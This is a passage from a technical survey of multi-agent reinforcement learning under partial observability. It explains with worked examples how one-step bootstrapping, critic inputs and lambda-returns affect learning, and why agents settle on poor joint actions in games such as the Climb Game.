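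Longer periods are not always better, since a policy with period 3 may be impossible to express with period 4. Each Q-function also gets only one update every $L$ steps, so learning needs more data. Another option is to add a regularisation term that rewards randomness, which makes Q-learning's policy stochastic but changes the objective. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) analyses this approach and combines it with periodic policies.

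### How a hidden push misleads the critic

Being able to represent a good stochastic policy does not protect actor-critic learning from a learning gap. Gözel calculates the gap exactly for a system with two coordinates. The agent sees and controls $v$, which it should keep near zero, and an unseen push $z$ keeps disturbing it:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = z + u, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = -z - 0.3\,v + \text{noise}$$

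The agent chooses the control $u$ every 0.05 units of time, and its cost per unit of time is $v^2 + u^2$. Its policy is $u = -kv$, plus random exploration during training, so it learns only the gain $k$. The best possible controller, which estimates $z$ from the whole history of $v$, has a cost of 0.1989. The best memoryless policy has a gain of 1.649 and a cost of 0.2196, so the policy-class gap is only 10.4%.

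The critic estimates future cost as a constant plus a linear term and $C v^2$, a form that can represent the true values exactly. The curvature $C$ measures how quickly the expected cost rises as $v$ moves away from zero. With one-step bootstrapping, Gözel's formula for it is equivalent to

$$C = \frac{0.05\,(1 + k^2)}{1 - \beta r^2} = 0.05\,(1 + k^2)\big(1 + \beta r^2 + (\beta r^2)^2 + \dots\big)$$

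where $\beta = 0.9975$ is the discount per step and $r$ is the correlation between one observation and the next. The series shows what goes wrong. One-step learning measures how much of a deviation survives a single step and assumes that the same fraction survives every later step. At the best memoryless gain, $r$ is about 0.996 because the hidden push replaces most of what the control removes. Compounded over 20 steps, this would leave a correlation of about 0.92, whereas the actual correlation after 20 steps is just under 0.6.

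The critic therefore learns a curvature of 16.7, whereas Gözel gives the true value as 1.11. The lower figure assumes that the control alone determines how fast a deviation dies away. However, a large $v$ usually comes with a push in the same direction. Including that effect raises the curvature of the expected cost for a known $v$ to about 3. By that measure, the critic's value is about five times too high instead of fifteen, which is still a large error. The actor's resting point is the same either way, because it depends on the curvature the critic learns.

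The actor balances the cost of stronger control against the benefit of a smaller $v$ at the next step, and the inflated curvature exaggerates the benefit. The actor's average update keeps raising the gain until $k$ reaches 24.79, where the cost is 0.2964, 35% above that of the best memoryless policy. The gain stops rising only because the agent acts at intervals; if it could act continuously, the average update would keep raising the gain indefinitely. At $k = 24.79$, each correction is about 1.24 times the current deviation, so $v$ overshoots, successive observations become less alike, and the critic's error shrinks relative to the cost of control.

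These results are about the average update, and Gözel does not prove that training converges to 24.79. All six simulated runs that started at the best gain moved away from it, reaching about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps.

### What exploration changes

Exploration noise makes successive observations less alike, which lowers the critic's curvature. When the time between decisions, $\Delta$, is short, the resting gain is $\chi / \Delta$, where $\chi$ solves

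$$\frac{\text{variance of exploration}}{\text{variance of the hidden push}} = \frac{(2 - \chi)\big(\sqrt{4 + \chi^2} - \chi\big)}{2\chi}$$

In the main example, the two variances are 0.09 and 0.3, which gives a gain of 25.8, close to the exact value of 24.79. Ten times as much exploration variance would lower the gain to about 8.5, but that is still five times the best gain, and its cost is about 23% higher. As exploration disappears, $\chi$ approaches 2, where the control becomes unstable.

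The cost varies much less than the gain. At high gain the control almost cancels the hidden push, so the cost is roughly the variance of the push, 0.3, regardless of the exact gain. Gözel simulated five kinds of push with the same variance and the same correlation over time. The resting gain ranged from 8.75 to 29.88, but the cost stayed within 7% of 0.3.

### Looking further ahead before bootstrapping

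In the example with observations X, Y and Z, a full return would give X and Y their correct values of 2 and 0, because it contains the reward that actually followed. The $\lambda$-return mixes returns of different lengths, as in MAPPO's advantage estimates. With $\lambda = 0.95$, it would give X and Y values of 1.95 and 0.05.

In Gözel's system, a longer lookahead measures how deviations die away over many steps instead of extrapolating from one. The actor's resting point then moves back towards the best memoryless policy:

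| $\lambda$ | Average lookahead, in steps | Cost at the resting point | Excess over the best memoryless policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2964 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2921 | 33% |
| 0.984 | 54 | 0.2699 | 23% |
| 0.99 | 80 | 0.2229 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 286 | 0.2198 | 0.1% |

Most of the improvement comes as $\lambda$ rises from 0.98 to 0.99, well above the common setting of 0.95. Across several versions of the system, the excess cost fell to half when the lookahead was 1.9 to 3.4 times the correlation time of the hidden push, which is the time it takes for the push to become largely unrelated to its earlier value. No setting is safe for every task. With $\lambda = 0.97$, the excess is 29.6% in the main example but 3.9% if the push fades twice as fast. MAPPO's common settings of $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ give an average lookahead of about 17 steps. By the ratio above, that would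 suit only hidden variables that change within about five to nine steps. The ratio comes from one linear system, so it gives a reason to tune $\lambda$ but not a reliable way to choose its value.

Older experiments show that the remedy also works for value-based learning. In *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, Loch and Singh (1998) tested Sarsa($\lambda$), which bootstraps from the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. In a grid world where the agent saw only the eight neighbouring squares, Sarsa($\lambda$) found the best memoryless policy. That policy took 416 steps in total from all the starting squares, compared with 404 for an agent that knew its position. Sarsa($\lambda$) also found the best memoryless policy in a smaller grid, which Loch and Singh confirmed by checking all 4,096 of them. Values of $\lambda$ between 0.8 and 0.975 worked best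 in all four of their tasks, so the agent did not need to learn from complete returns to the end of the episode.

Longer returns can also help for other reasons, such as spreading rewards to earlier steps faster. In a single-agent Atari study, *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replacing 16-step returns with one-step returns lowered the average score from 2.79 to 1.05, a larger drop than from removing any other component. *Reconciling λ-Returns with Experience Replay* (2018) compared a replay method using $\lambda$-returns with three-step DQN when agents saw only one frame at a time, which hides how fast objects are moving. The relative results were much the same as with fuller observations. A gain from longer returns therefore does not by itself show that hidden information was distorting the values.

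### When memory did not help

Gözel also trained PPO agents with neural networks on the same system. Some saw only the current $v$, and others saw the last 32 values, which contain enough information to estimate the hidden push. Each version trained for ten million steps in five runs. The median costs were:

| $\lambda$ | Predicted resting point | Current observation only | Last 32 observations |
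|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2921 | 0.3175 | 0.3165 |
| 0.99 | 0.2229 | 0.2338 | 0.2265 |

Changing $\lambda$ made a large difference, but adding memory made almost none. With 32 observations, an agent could in principle have beaten the best memoryless cost of 0.2196, but no run did.

With a fixed amount of exploration, all five agents at $\lambda = 0.9$ lost the good policy, while four of five at $\lambda = 0.99$ kept it. Gözel had expected the failures at $\lambda = 0.9$ to come from exploration dying out late in training, and had recorded a prediction that fixed exploration would prevent them. In further runs, the number of agents that stayed at high gain showed no trend as the exploration variance rose from 0.001 to 0.09. This is consistent with the formula, which predicts resting gains above 25 throughout that range.

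The tests are weaker evidence against memory in general, because they cover only one system and one algorithm and include no recurrent networks. An earlier implementation did reach the best memoryless cost at $\lambda = 0.9$ with 32 observations in a shorter run, and Gözel has not found out why the two implementations differ. In some runs, the gain also rose and then collapsed to nearly zero, which the theory does not explain.

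Memory clearly helped in the smaller grid. When Loch and Singh gave their agent one past observation there, its average reward per action rose from 0.024 to 0.112. They used $\lambda = 0.9$, so the agent also had a fairly long lookahead.

A network may also need to be trained directly to remember useful information. In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) measure missing information by the difference between values learned with two settings of $\lambda$. They prove that this difference is zero when the agent's input is Markov and almost always non-zero in a broad class of partially observable tasks. Their PPO agent has two recurrent value networks and trains its memory partly to reduce the difference between them. It often did significantly better than a recurrent agent with a single value network,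 and never worse.

### Team-mates' histories as part of the hidden state

Gözel's analysis and the two-state example each concern a single agent. They apply most directly to a team when the team-mates' policies are fixed, because the learning agent then faces a single-agent problem whose hidden state includes its team-mates' memories, as Nair and colleagues showed. If those memories can take only finitely many values, the convergence result for Q-learning applies to an independent learner in such a team, under the same conditions on exploration.

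Team-mates' memories can cause aliasing even when every agent sees the whole physical world. Suppose a robot can ring a bell before it reaches a door. If a team-mate heard the bell, it opens the door and the team earns 2. Otherwise the team earns nothing. The door looks the same to the robot in both cases. If the robot has no memory and rings half the time, one-step learning gives the door a value of 1, so ringing and not ringing both get a value of 1. The robot never learns that ringing is useful, even though the team-mate responds perfectly. It would learn this if it used a $\lambda$-return or remembered whether it had rung.

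An independent Q-learner that takes its full history as input has the correct one-step target as long as its team-mates' policies stay fixed, because that history includes all the information available to it about their memories. Value errors caused by changes in those policies are due to non-stationarity. If the learner's network fails to retain a relevant earlier observation, the resulting errors are due to aliasing, and freezing the team-mates' policies would not correct them.

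A critic can face the same problem with the memories of the actors it trains. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues' recurrent actors failed with a memoryless critic, which could not determine what the actors remembered. Giving the critic the full physical state would not necessarily supply that information. In Gözel's system, a critic that receives both coordinates removes the learning gap, but the hidden push there has no private memory beyond its current value.

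In *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments*, Zhaikhan, Khammassi and Sayed (2025) have agents exchange beliefs about the state with their neighbours while they learn, so that their policies depend on these beliefs instead of on separate private histories. The guarantee of near-optimal performance requires the state to change slowly, and the agents need a communication network.

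The same calculation would hold if Gözel's hidden push came from an unseen team-mate that reacts to $v$ in a fixed, linear way. If the team-mate is learning, its push may become stronger or last longer during training, so a lookahead that was long enough at first could become too short. The single-agent theory does not predict where two such learners would end up.

### Longer returns in teams

Both value-based and actor-critic multi-agent methods already use longer returns. Foerster and colleagues trained COMA's centralised critic on $\lambda$-returns, and PQN-VDN uses them to learn values from fresh data. *SMIX(λ)* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) added them to a QMIX-style network trained from a replay buffer, and outperformed COMA, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN on the StarCraft benchmark.

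Neither extreme of lookahead was reliable. Full returns did worst on the battle 3s5z, while one-step targets did worst on 2s_vs_1sc. SMIX($\lambda$) also differs from QMIX in bootstrapping from the actions the team took instead of the highest-valued ones, so its advantage over QMIX may not come only from the longer returns. None of these comparisons varied how much the agents could see, so they don't test whether longer returns help teams by reducing aliasing.

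Longer returns also have greater drawbacks in a team, because they include every agent's random choices over more steps and, with replay, the team's old choices. A ten-step return depends on nine joint actions after the first. If each of five agents would still make the stored choice 95% of the time, all nine joint actions match the team's current choices only about 10% of the time. Yao and colleagues do not correct for this mismatch with importance weights, arguing that replayed data usually stays close enough to the current policy.

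When a team learns from a large buffer, shorter returns therefore make its values less dependent on team-mates' past behaviour but more vulnerable to missing information. MAPPO and PQN-VDN largely avoid this trade-off by using fresh data, though the extra noise still affects them.

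## What the critic should see during training

An actor must choose actions from its own history, but its critic can use any information available during training. Researchers have mostly assumed that a critic with more information is better, but results from Lyu, Xiao and colleagues contradict much of this view. Lowe and colleagues wrote that such a critic makes learning easier and helps agents to coordinate, and later papers credited centralised critics with reducing variance, stabilising training or speeding it up. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lyu, Xiao and colleagues objected that nobody had proved these claims and that most methods took the centralised critic for granted. The same group studied state-based critics in 2022, and Lyu and colleagues combined the two analyses in 2024.

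### Why joint histories do not change the average update

Compare a local critic, which estimates $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ from one agent's history and action, with a joint-history critic, which estimates $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ from everyone's. Suppose that both are exact for the current policies. Three steps show that they give agent $i$ the same update on average:

1. Agent $i$'s expected return, given what it knows, is the average of the joint values over what its team-mates may have observed and may do:

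$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[ Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i \big]$$

2. With the joint-history critic, the average update is $\mathbb{E}\big[ Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \big]$. Group the samples that have the same $h_i$ and $a_i$. Within a group, $\nabla \log \pi_i$ is constant, so only the joint value needs averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h_i, a_i}\Big[ \mathbb{E}\big[ Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i \big] \, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \Big]$$

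3. By step 1, the inner average is $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$. What remains is the average update with the local critic.

The joint-history critic therefore cannot lead the actors towards a joint policy that requires them to share observations. But it doesn't make them more likely to coordinate either. It may assign a very high value to one joint action, but each actor's update averages the critic's values over what its team-mates currently do. In the Climb Game, a standard test of coordination, agents with either critic settled on the same inferior joint action.

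The theorem assumes on-policy data as well as exact critics, so it does not cover MADDPG, which trains on replayed experience. MADDPG's large lead over independent DDPG in the communication task therefore does not contradict the theorem.

### Where the extra variance comes from

Since the two updates have the same average, their variances differ only in their mean squares. Grouping the samples in the same way gives the difference:

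$$\text{Var}(\hat{g}_{\text{joint}}) - \text{Var}(\hat{g}_{\text{local}}) = \mathbb{E}_{h_i, a_i}\Big[ \text{Var}\big( Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i \big) \, \lVert \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \rVert^2 \Big]$$

Neither factor on the right can be negative, so the joint-history critic's update has at least as much variance as the local critic's. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with the Morning Game, in which two agents make breakfast together:

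| | Agent 2 chooses milk | Agent 2 chooses vodka |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses cereal | 3 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses pickles | 0 | 1 |

If both agents choose between cereal and pickles with equal probability, a local critic gives agent 1 a value of 1.5 for cereal and 0.5 for pickles. A joint critic gives cereal a value of 3 or 0 and pickles a value of 0 or 1, depending on what agent 2 chose. If agent 1's only parameter is its log-odds of choosing cereal, $\nabla \log \pi_1$ is +0.5 for cereal and −0.5 for pickles. Multiplying these by the critic's values gives updates of +0.75 and −0.25 with the local critic, and +1.5, 0, 0 and −0.5 with the joint critic. Both sets average +0.25, but the variance is 0.25 with the local critic and 0.56 with the joint critic.

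Subtracting the expected reward of 1 as a baseline makes every local update +0.25, which leaves no variance. The joint critic's variance falls only to 0.31, and COMA's counterfactual baseline would lower it to 0.25. More training does not reduce this variance, because the joint critic's values are already correct and vary only with agent 2's choices.

Team-mates' private observations add variance in the same way. In another of their examples, two agents each observe a random bit and then choose a bit. The team earns 10 if both agents choose the bit the other observed, −10 if neither does, and 0 otherwise. If the agents choose at random, a local critic's value is always 0, while a joint-history critic's value is 10 a quarter of the time, −10 a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 50.

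These results apply to critics whose estimate of $Q$ replaces the return. IPPO, MAPPO and the pseudocode from Lyu and colleagues instead use critics that estimate $V$, and combine those estimates with the rewards the team actually received. In the Morning Game, a local and a joint critic of this kind would both estimate an expected reward of 1. Both updates would therefore use the actual reward minus 1, and Agent 2's choice would add the same noise to both.

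A better-informed $V$ can reduce the noise. Suppose that a hidden condition adds 10 to the return in half of all episodes, whatever the agent does. A critic that receives this condition as input subtracts the 10 when it applies, while a local critic leaves the variation in the advantage. So the common belief about variance can be correct when the critic is a baseline for sampled returns, but it is wrong when an exact joint $Q$ replaces those returns.

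Liu and colleagues studied the baseline case with a single policy trained in many variants of one environment. Without the variant as an input, a critic has to average values across variants, so its baseline is too low in easy variants and too high in hard ones. Poor actions in easy variants can therefore look better than expected. Giving only the critic an index of the variant raised the average return on unseen terrains in a walking task from 90.7 to 155.6 or 190.4, depending on the critic's design. On unseen levels of 16 video games, it raised the aggregate score by 21% or 41%.

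### How a state-based critic goes wrong

The true state is usually much shorter than a joint history, and it contains facts that no agent has observed. COMA used a state-based critic, and many later methods did the same. But the state leaves out what the agents know. A team that has located the tiger and a team that has heard nothing may be in the same state, but they will act differently and can expect different returns.

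Lyu and colleagues work this out for Dec-Tiger, in a version where opening a door ends the episode. Both agents listen twice. Each then opens the door opposite the side where it heard the tiger more often, or picks a door at random if it heard the tiger once on each side. Each agent picks the treasure door with probability 0.85, the same as after a single sound, so the expected reward for opening the doors is again about −12.2 (−12.175 before rounding). Listening twice adds a reward of −4, so without discounting the true value at the start is −16.175.

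A state-based critic has no way to tell the first step from the third. Each episode spends three steps in the same state, two of them listening and one opening doors. The critic therefore learns as if the agents listened again with probability 2/3 and opened doors with probability 1/3, regardless of how often they had already listened:

$$Q = -2 + \tfrac{2}{3} Q + \tfrac{1}{3} (-12.175)$$

The solution is $Q = -18.175$. It is 2 too low at the start, because an agent that stops with probability 1/3 after each listen would listen three times on average instead of twice. The value is the same whichever side the tiger is on, so no weighting of the two states can change it. Yet the true value of listening once more depends heavily on what the agents have heard:

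| Joint history | True value of both listening | State-based critic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing heard yet | −16.175 | −18.175 |
| Both heard "left" twice | 17.93 | −18.175 |
| One heard "left" twice, the other "right" twice | −102 | −18.175 |

In the second row, the agents lose 2 by listening and then almost certainly open the treasure door together. The paper's figure of 19.93 omits this penalty. The first and third rows show the main idea of the general proof. In both, the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, so any average of state values over the possible states must be the same for both histories, even though their true values differ by about 86.

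Part of the error comes from bootstrapping. If the critic learned from complete returns, its value for listening would be −15.175, the average of the correct values at the first and second steps, but it would still give the same value to every history.

Lyu and colleagues also prove that such errors can make the policy gradient wrong, not only the values. An example with one agent shows how the update can point in the wrong direction. The agent must guess which way up a hidden coin lies, for a reward of +10 if right and −10 if wrong, and can first look at the coin for a reward of −1. Looking and then guessing correctly is worth 9, while guessing blind is worth 0 on average. Suppose the agent looks in 5% of episodes and always guesses correctly after looking. The average return is 0.45, and a bootstrapped state-based critic assigns this value to the state. Looking doesn't change the state,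 so the critic values looking at −1 + 0.45 = −0.55. Guessing blind still averages 0, so the actor learns to look less often. The update favours looking only if the agent already looks in more than one episode in nine.

This failure comes entirely from hidden information, so it can occur with a single agent. It is most serious when agents must give up reward to gather information, because a state-based critic assigns no value to knowing more.

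Longer returns reduce this bias. With $\lambda = 1$, GAE uses the critic only as a baseline, and a baseline that depends on the state causes no bias, because the agent's current action does not affect the current state. With MAPPO's common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$ and no discounting, the estimated advantage of looking over guessing in the coin problem is about 8.5, close to the correct 9. But if 50 steps passed between looking and guessing, the later reward would have about 8% of its full weight. A state-based critic can therefore work well in PPO when the agent uses information soon after getting it, and still fail when the agent needs it much later.

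### Combining the history with the state

Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, proposed a remedy for single agents, which Lyu and colleagues extended to teams. The critic receives the joint history and the state together. Its values satisfy

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid \mathbf{h}}\big[ Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a}) \big]$$

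so they average to the correct history value, and the argument used for joint histories shows that the expected gradient is correct too. The history determines how the agents will act from here on, while the state makes the critic's prediction of the rewards more precise.

In Dec-Tiger, after both agents have heard "left" twice, a history-state critic assigns another round of listening a value of 18 if the tiger is on the left and −52 if it is on the right. Given the agents' observations, the tiger is on the left with 99.9% probability, so the weighted average is 17.93, which is the correct value. At the start, the critic assigns −16.175 in both states.

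The price is more variance, because the state varies even when the joint history doesn't. If both agents open the left door before hearing anything, a history-based critic values this at −15, while a history-state critic values it at +20 or −50. For exact $Q$-critics, the variances follow the order

$$\text{Var}(\hat{g}_{\text{history-state}}) \geq \text{Var}(\hat{g}_{\text{joint}}) \geq \text{Var}(\hat{g}_{\text{local}})$$

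State-based critics have no fixed place in this order. When a state-based critic is unbiased, its variance is at least as high as the joint-history critic's.

### How the critics compare in experiments

Based on these theorems alone, local critics should be the best choice, since they have no bias and the least variance. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, local and joint-history critics performed about equally well on most tasks, and local critics usually did better on the rest. Most of the results were averaged over 20 training runs.

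Dec-Tiger was one such task. With the joint-history critic, the agents stopped listening and both opened an agreed door on the first step, which earns −15 on average. If both agents listened five times and then opened the door opposite the side where they had heard the tiger more often, they would earn about +3.7. Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure to variance, arguing that unstable policies rarely open the right door together, so the agents learn to avoid the penalty for opening different doors.

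If their agents used one-step errors from $V$-critics, as in the pseudocode, the theorem about $Q$-critics does not settle the question. The choice of critic would then largely determine which actions get noisy updates. Under the listen-twice policy, a joint-history critic's estimate after the second round of listening can range from +19.9 to −100, because the joint history already determines whether the agents will disagree. A local critic's estimate is either −0.9 or −45.3, and most of the one-step error comes when the doors open. Noisier updates for listening would fit the result, but the experiment did not isolate this cause.

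Lyu and colleagues tested how well the critics scale on Capture Target, in which agents must catch a moving target simultaneously. As the grid grew from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12, the joint-history critic fell behind the local critics. They attribute this to the greater variety of team-mates' observations, but a larger grid also makes the joint value function harder to learn, so the comparison does not show that variance was responsible. In several navigation tasks where agents only had to avoid colliding for a few steps, local critics reliably reached the best solution, while some runs with the joint-history critic struggled.

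State-based critics did much better than the theory suggests. When Lyu and colleagues trained COMA with different critics on StarCraft battles, the state-based version performed best in most of them. It also did best in Move Box, where two agents earn 100 for pushing a box to a distant target and 10 for a nearer one. Agents with local or joint-history critics pushed the box to the nearer target, while those with the state-based critic reached the distant one. The state-based critic's bias may have helped here by moving the agents away from a poor solution, but the theory gives no reason to expect the bias to favour better solutions in general. In a recycling task that also needed cooperation, the agents failed to cooperate whichever critic was used.

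In Predator and Prey, the history-state critic clearly outperformed critics that received only the history or only the state, especially late in training. It did about as well as they did on most other tasks, and usually better on the more complicated or less observable ones.

### Why theoretically worse critics can win

Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that the theorems assume exact critics, whereas real ones have to be learned. A local critic is the hardest to learn because it must extract what matters from a long history and average over team-mates whose behaviour keeps changing. Bootstrapping also spreads its outdated estimates to earlier steps. A state is shorter than a history and needs no memory, so its values are often easier to learn. The critics with the least variance in theory therefore tend to have the largest errors when they are learned.

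The bias of a state-based critic can also be small, as in the StarCraft battles, where an agent observes the units within a fixed range without noise and more distant units rarely affect what it should do. If every agent's observation is a fixed function of the state and the policies are reactive, the bias disappears, because the state determines the probabilities of all the agents' future actions. If observations are noisy, the bias can remain even for reactive policies, because the same state can lead to different observations and so to different actions.

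Lyu and colleagues recommend history-state critics for unfamiliar tasks and advise against state-only critics when agents must gather information. They suggest local critics as the default when centralised training is hard to arrange.

Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, analyse critics that are still learning. An asymmetric algorithm is one whose critic receives information that the actor lacks. They consider a single agent whose memory $m$ may lose part of its history, and linear critics that look $k$ steps ahead before bootstrapping. For a critic that receives only $m$, the bound on its error includes a term for aliasing, which grows with

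$$\frac{2}{1 - \gamma} \, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{j \geq 0} \gamma^{jk} \, \big\lVert P(s \mid m_{jk}) - P(s \mid h_{jk}) \big\rVert_{\text{TV}} \Big]$$

The total variation distance inside the sum measures how much the belief about the state given the agent's memory differs from the belief given its full history. For example, an agent in Dec-Tiger that has heard "right" and then "left" should consider the tiger equally likely to be on either side. If it remembers only the last sound, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, and the distance is 0.35. A longer lookahead leaves fewer terms in the sum, which is consistent with the benefit of longer returns under partial observability.

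If the critic receives the state as well as $m$, this term vanishes, because the state and the memory together contain everything needed to predict what happens next, even though the memory alone does not. A second error term, in the bound on the policy's return, also vanishes. But another term may grow, because the algorithm has to fit the critic's advantages with a function of only the agent's memory and action, which is harder when the advantages depend on the hidden state.

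These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound does not prove that the algorithm learns faster, but they do identify a benefit that the theorems about exact critics leave out. In a team, the critic would need all the agents' memories as well as the state.

A correct gradient doesn't guarantee fast learning either. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, the basic asymmetric algorithm can need a number of samples that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. This holds even when observations always carry at least a certain amount of information about the state and the algorithm stores its policy and values in tables. Lambrechts and colleagues note that the same paper also gives a provably sample-efficient algorithm that learns a model and approximates the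 agent's beliefs.

### Giving the critic only part of the state

The full state may be unavailable even in training, or may consist mostly of irrelevant detail. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that a critic can combine the agent's history with any signal $u$ that depends on the state. Its values average to the correct ones,

$$\mathbb{E}_{u \mid h}\big[ Q(h, u, a) \big] = Q(h, a)$$

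so the expected gradient is unchanged. The signal could be one extra sensor, or even the action that an expert with full information would choose.

The theorem is for a single agent, but it also applies to teams if the team-mates' histories count as part of the hidden state. An agent's critic can therefore receive the agent's own history plus any information about the world or the team-mates' memories. Joint-history and history-state critics fit this description, but a state-only critic does not because it leaves out the agent's own history.

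Ebi and colleagues compared critics on twelve single-agent tasks, with 20 runs each. Critics with a partial signal often matched or beat critics with the full state. In Concentration, a card-matching game, the full-state critic struggled to converge, probably because its input was large and mostly irrelevant. But the full state was slightly better in two of the navigation tasks, and a plain history critic did best in a task that required remembering the first item shown. For six of the twelve tasks, Ebi and colleagues show only the best partial signal they tried, which favours their method.

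They also tested which signals help, using an artificial problem whose state has five features. The agent observes features 1 and 2, but the reward depends almost entirely on features 4 and 5. The table gives the area under the learning curve, averaged over ten runs:

| Features added to the critic's input | Area under the learning curve (thousands) |
|---|---|
| None | 106 |
| 3 | 108 |
| 4 | 108 |
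| 5 | 110 |
| 4 and 5 | 123 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 119 |

The standard deviations are between 16,000 and 20,000, so the difference between the last two rows is too small to show that the irrelevant feature did harm. The gain from adding features 4 and 5 together is clearer.

Ebi and colleagues propose choosing signals before training, using a statistical test on episodes collected with a random policy. The test predicts both the return and the signal from the agent's history and action, then checks whether the two prediction errors are related. If they are, the signal contains information about the return that the history lacks. In the artificial problem, the test's average p-value was below 0.05 only for the two sets that contained both features 4 and 5. However, random behaviour may never reach the situations in which a signal matters. In Dec-Tiger, for example, two agents acting at random would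 both listen on the first two steps in only one episode out of 81, so the test would have little data on how the sounds they hear relate to the return when those sounds disagree.

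## Whether agents find the best joint action

Two agents that see the whole state, remember everything and learn from fresh data can still settle on a joint action worth less than half as much as the best one. This happens when an agent's best action gives a high reward only if its team-mate chooses the matching action, and a low reward when averaged over what the team-mate currently does. This problem is called relative overgeneralisation, or action shadowing. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, treat relative overgeneralisation as a special case of action shadowing, but many authors do not distinguish the two.

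The standard example is the Climb Game, which comes from Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. The agents choose once, at the same time, and there is no state to hide:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

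If agent 2 chooses at random, agent 1's expected payoff is −19/3 from A, −23/3 from B and 11/3 from C. C is also agent 2's best choice if agent 1 chooses at random. Both agents therefore play C more often, and each is then even less likely to have a partner that plays A.

Suppose agent 2 plays A with probability $p$ and splits the rest evenly between B and C. For agent 1, A is then worth $11p - 15(1 - p)$ and C is worth $5.5(1 - p)$, so A is better only if

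$$26p - 15 > 5.5(1 - p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.65$$

Agent 2's threshold for joining is 61%. Each threshold also depends on what the partner does the rest of the time. Agent 1's is 31% if agent 2 otherwise plays C and 77% if agent 2 otherwise plays B.

The pair need not stop at (C, C), which is not an equilibrium. Agent 2 can get a reward of 6 instead of 5 by switching to B, although its expected reward is higher only once agent 1 tries A and B less than 4% of the time each. Agent 1 can then switch to B too, for a reward of 7. The agents stop improving at (B, B), because if either one switches to A alone, the reward falls from 7 to −30.

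Wei and Luke write that the problem needs at least three actions per agent. This is true if team-mates act uniformly at random, because with only two actions the agents cannot both prefer their action in a worse equilibrium. But two actions can be enough if team-mates favour one of them. In the left-right game, where the agents get 10 if both turn left and 5 if both turn right, turning right is better for either agent as long as the other turns left less than a third of the time.

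### What each method learns from the table

Independent Q-learning estimates these averages. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) ran it 500 times on the Climb Game, with the exploration schedule tuned as well as they could, and it found the best joint action in 16% of trials. On a related game with a penalty of −100, the results depended heavily on the schedule. Q-learning found an optimal joint action in 97% of trials when the randomness of its choices fell by 0.3% per play, in 73% when it fell by 0.2%, and in none when it fell by 10%.

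An actor-critic method does no better. With a local critic, the advantages under random play are −2.9 for A, −4.2 for B and +7.1 for C, so the actor moves towards C. A centralised critic learns that (A, A) is worth 11, but the actor's average update is the same as with a local critic. Lyu and colleagues trained both versions 50 times, and both converged to (C, C). A central controller that chose both agents' actions always found (A, A). B would have been a better reply for agent 2 at (C, C), but the actors probably stayed there because a policy that rarely selects B gets almost no updates for it.

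Claus and Boutilier had found much the same in value-based learning. Their joint-action learners saw the partner's actions, learned a value for every joint action and counted how often the partner chose each action. They performed little better than independent learners because they used these counts to turn the joint values back into averages over the partner's actions.

Value decomposition also leads both agents to choose C. VDN's sum of per-agent values ranks each agent's actions by their average reward, and with uniform data it values (C, C) at 8.8. QMIX's best monotonic fit to the nine rewards gives (C, C) its correct value of 5 and (A, A) only 4.25, so it narrowly favours (C, C). Weighted QMIX is meant to correct this kind of error.

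Agents also prefer safe actions in games with more than one step. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that trained agents tend to take a non-cooperative option whenever one is still available. Relative overgeneralisation would produce this tendency, but agents would also show it if the safe option were easier to discover.

### A smaller step for bad surprises

If low rewards mostly come from a team-mate's exploration, an agent can afford to take them less seriously. Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, uses two learning rates. With $\delta$ as the temporal-difference error,

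$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(h_i, a_i) + \begin{cases} \alpha \, \delta & \text{if } \delta \geq 0 \\ \beta \, \delta & \text{if } \delta < 0 \end{cases} \qquad 0 < \beta < \alpha$$

In the Climb Game with a random partner and $\beta = \alpha / 10$, agent 1's estimates settle around 6.7 for A, 3.3 for B and 5.4 for C. Agent 2 also comes to prefer A. However, if $\beta$ is more than a seventh of $\alpha$, agent 1 still prefers C.

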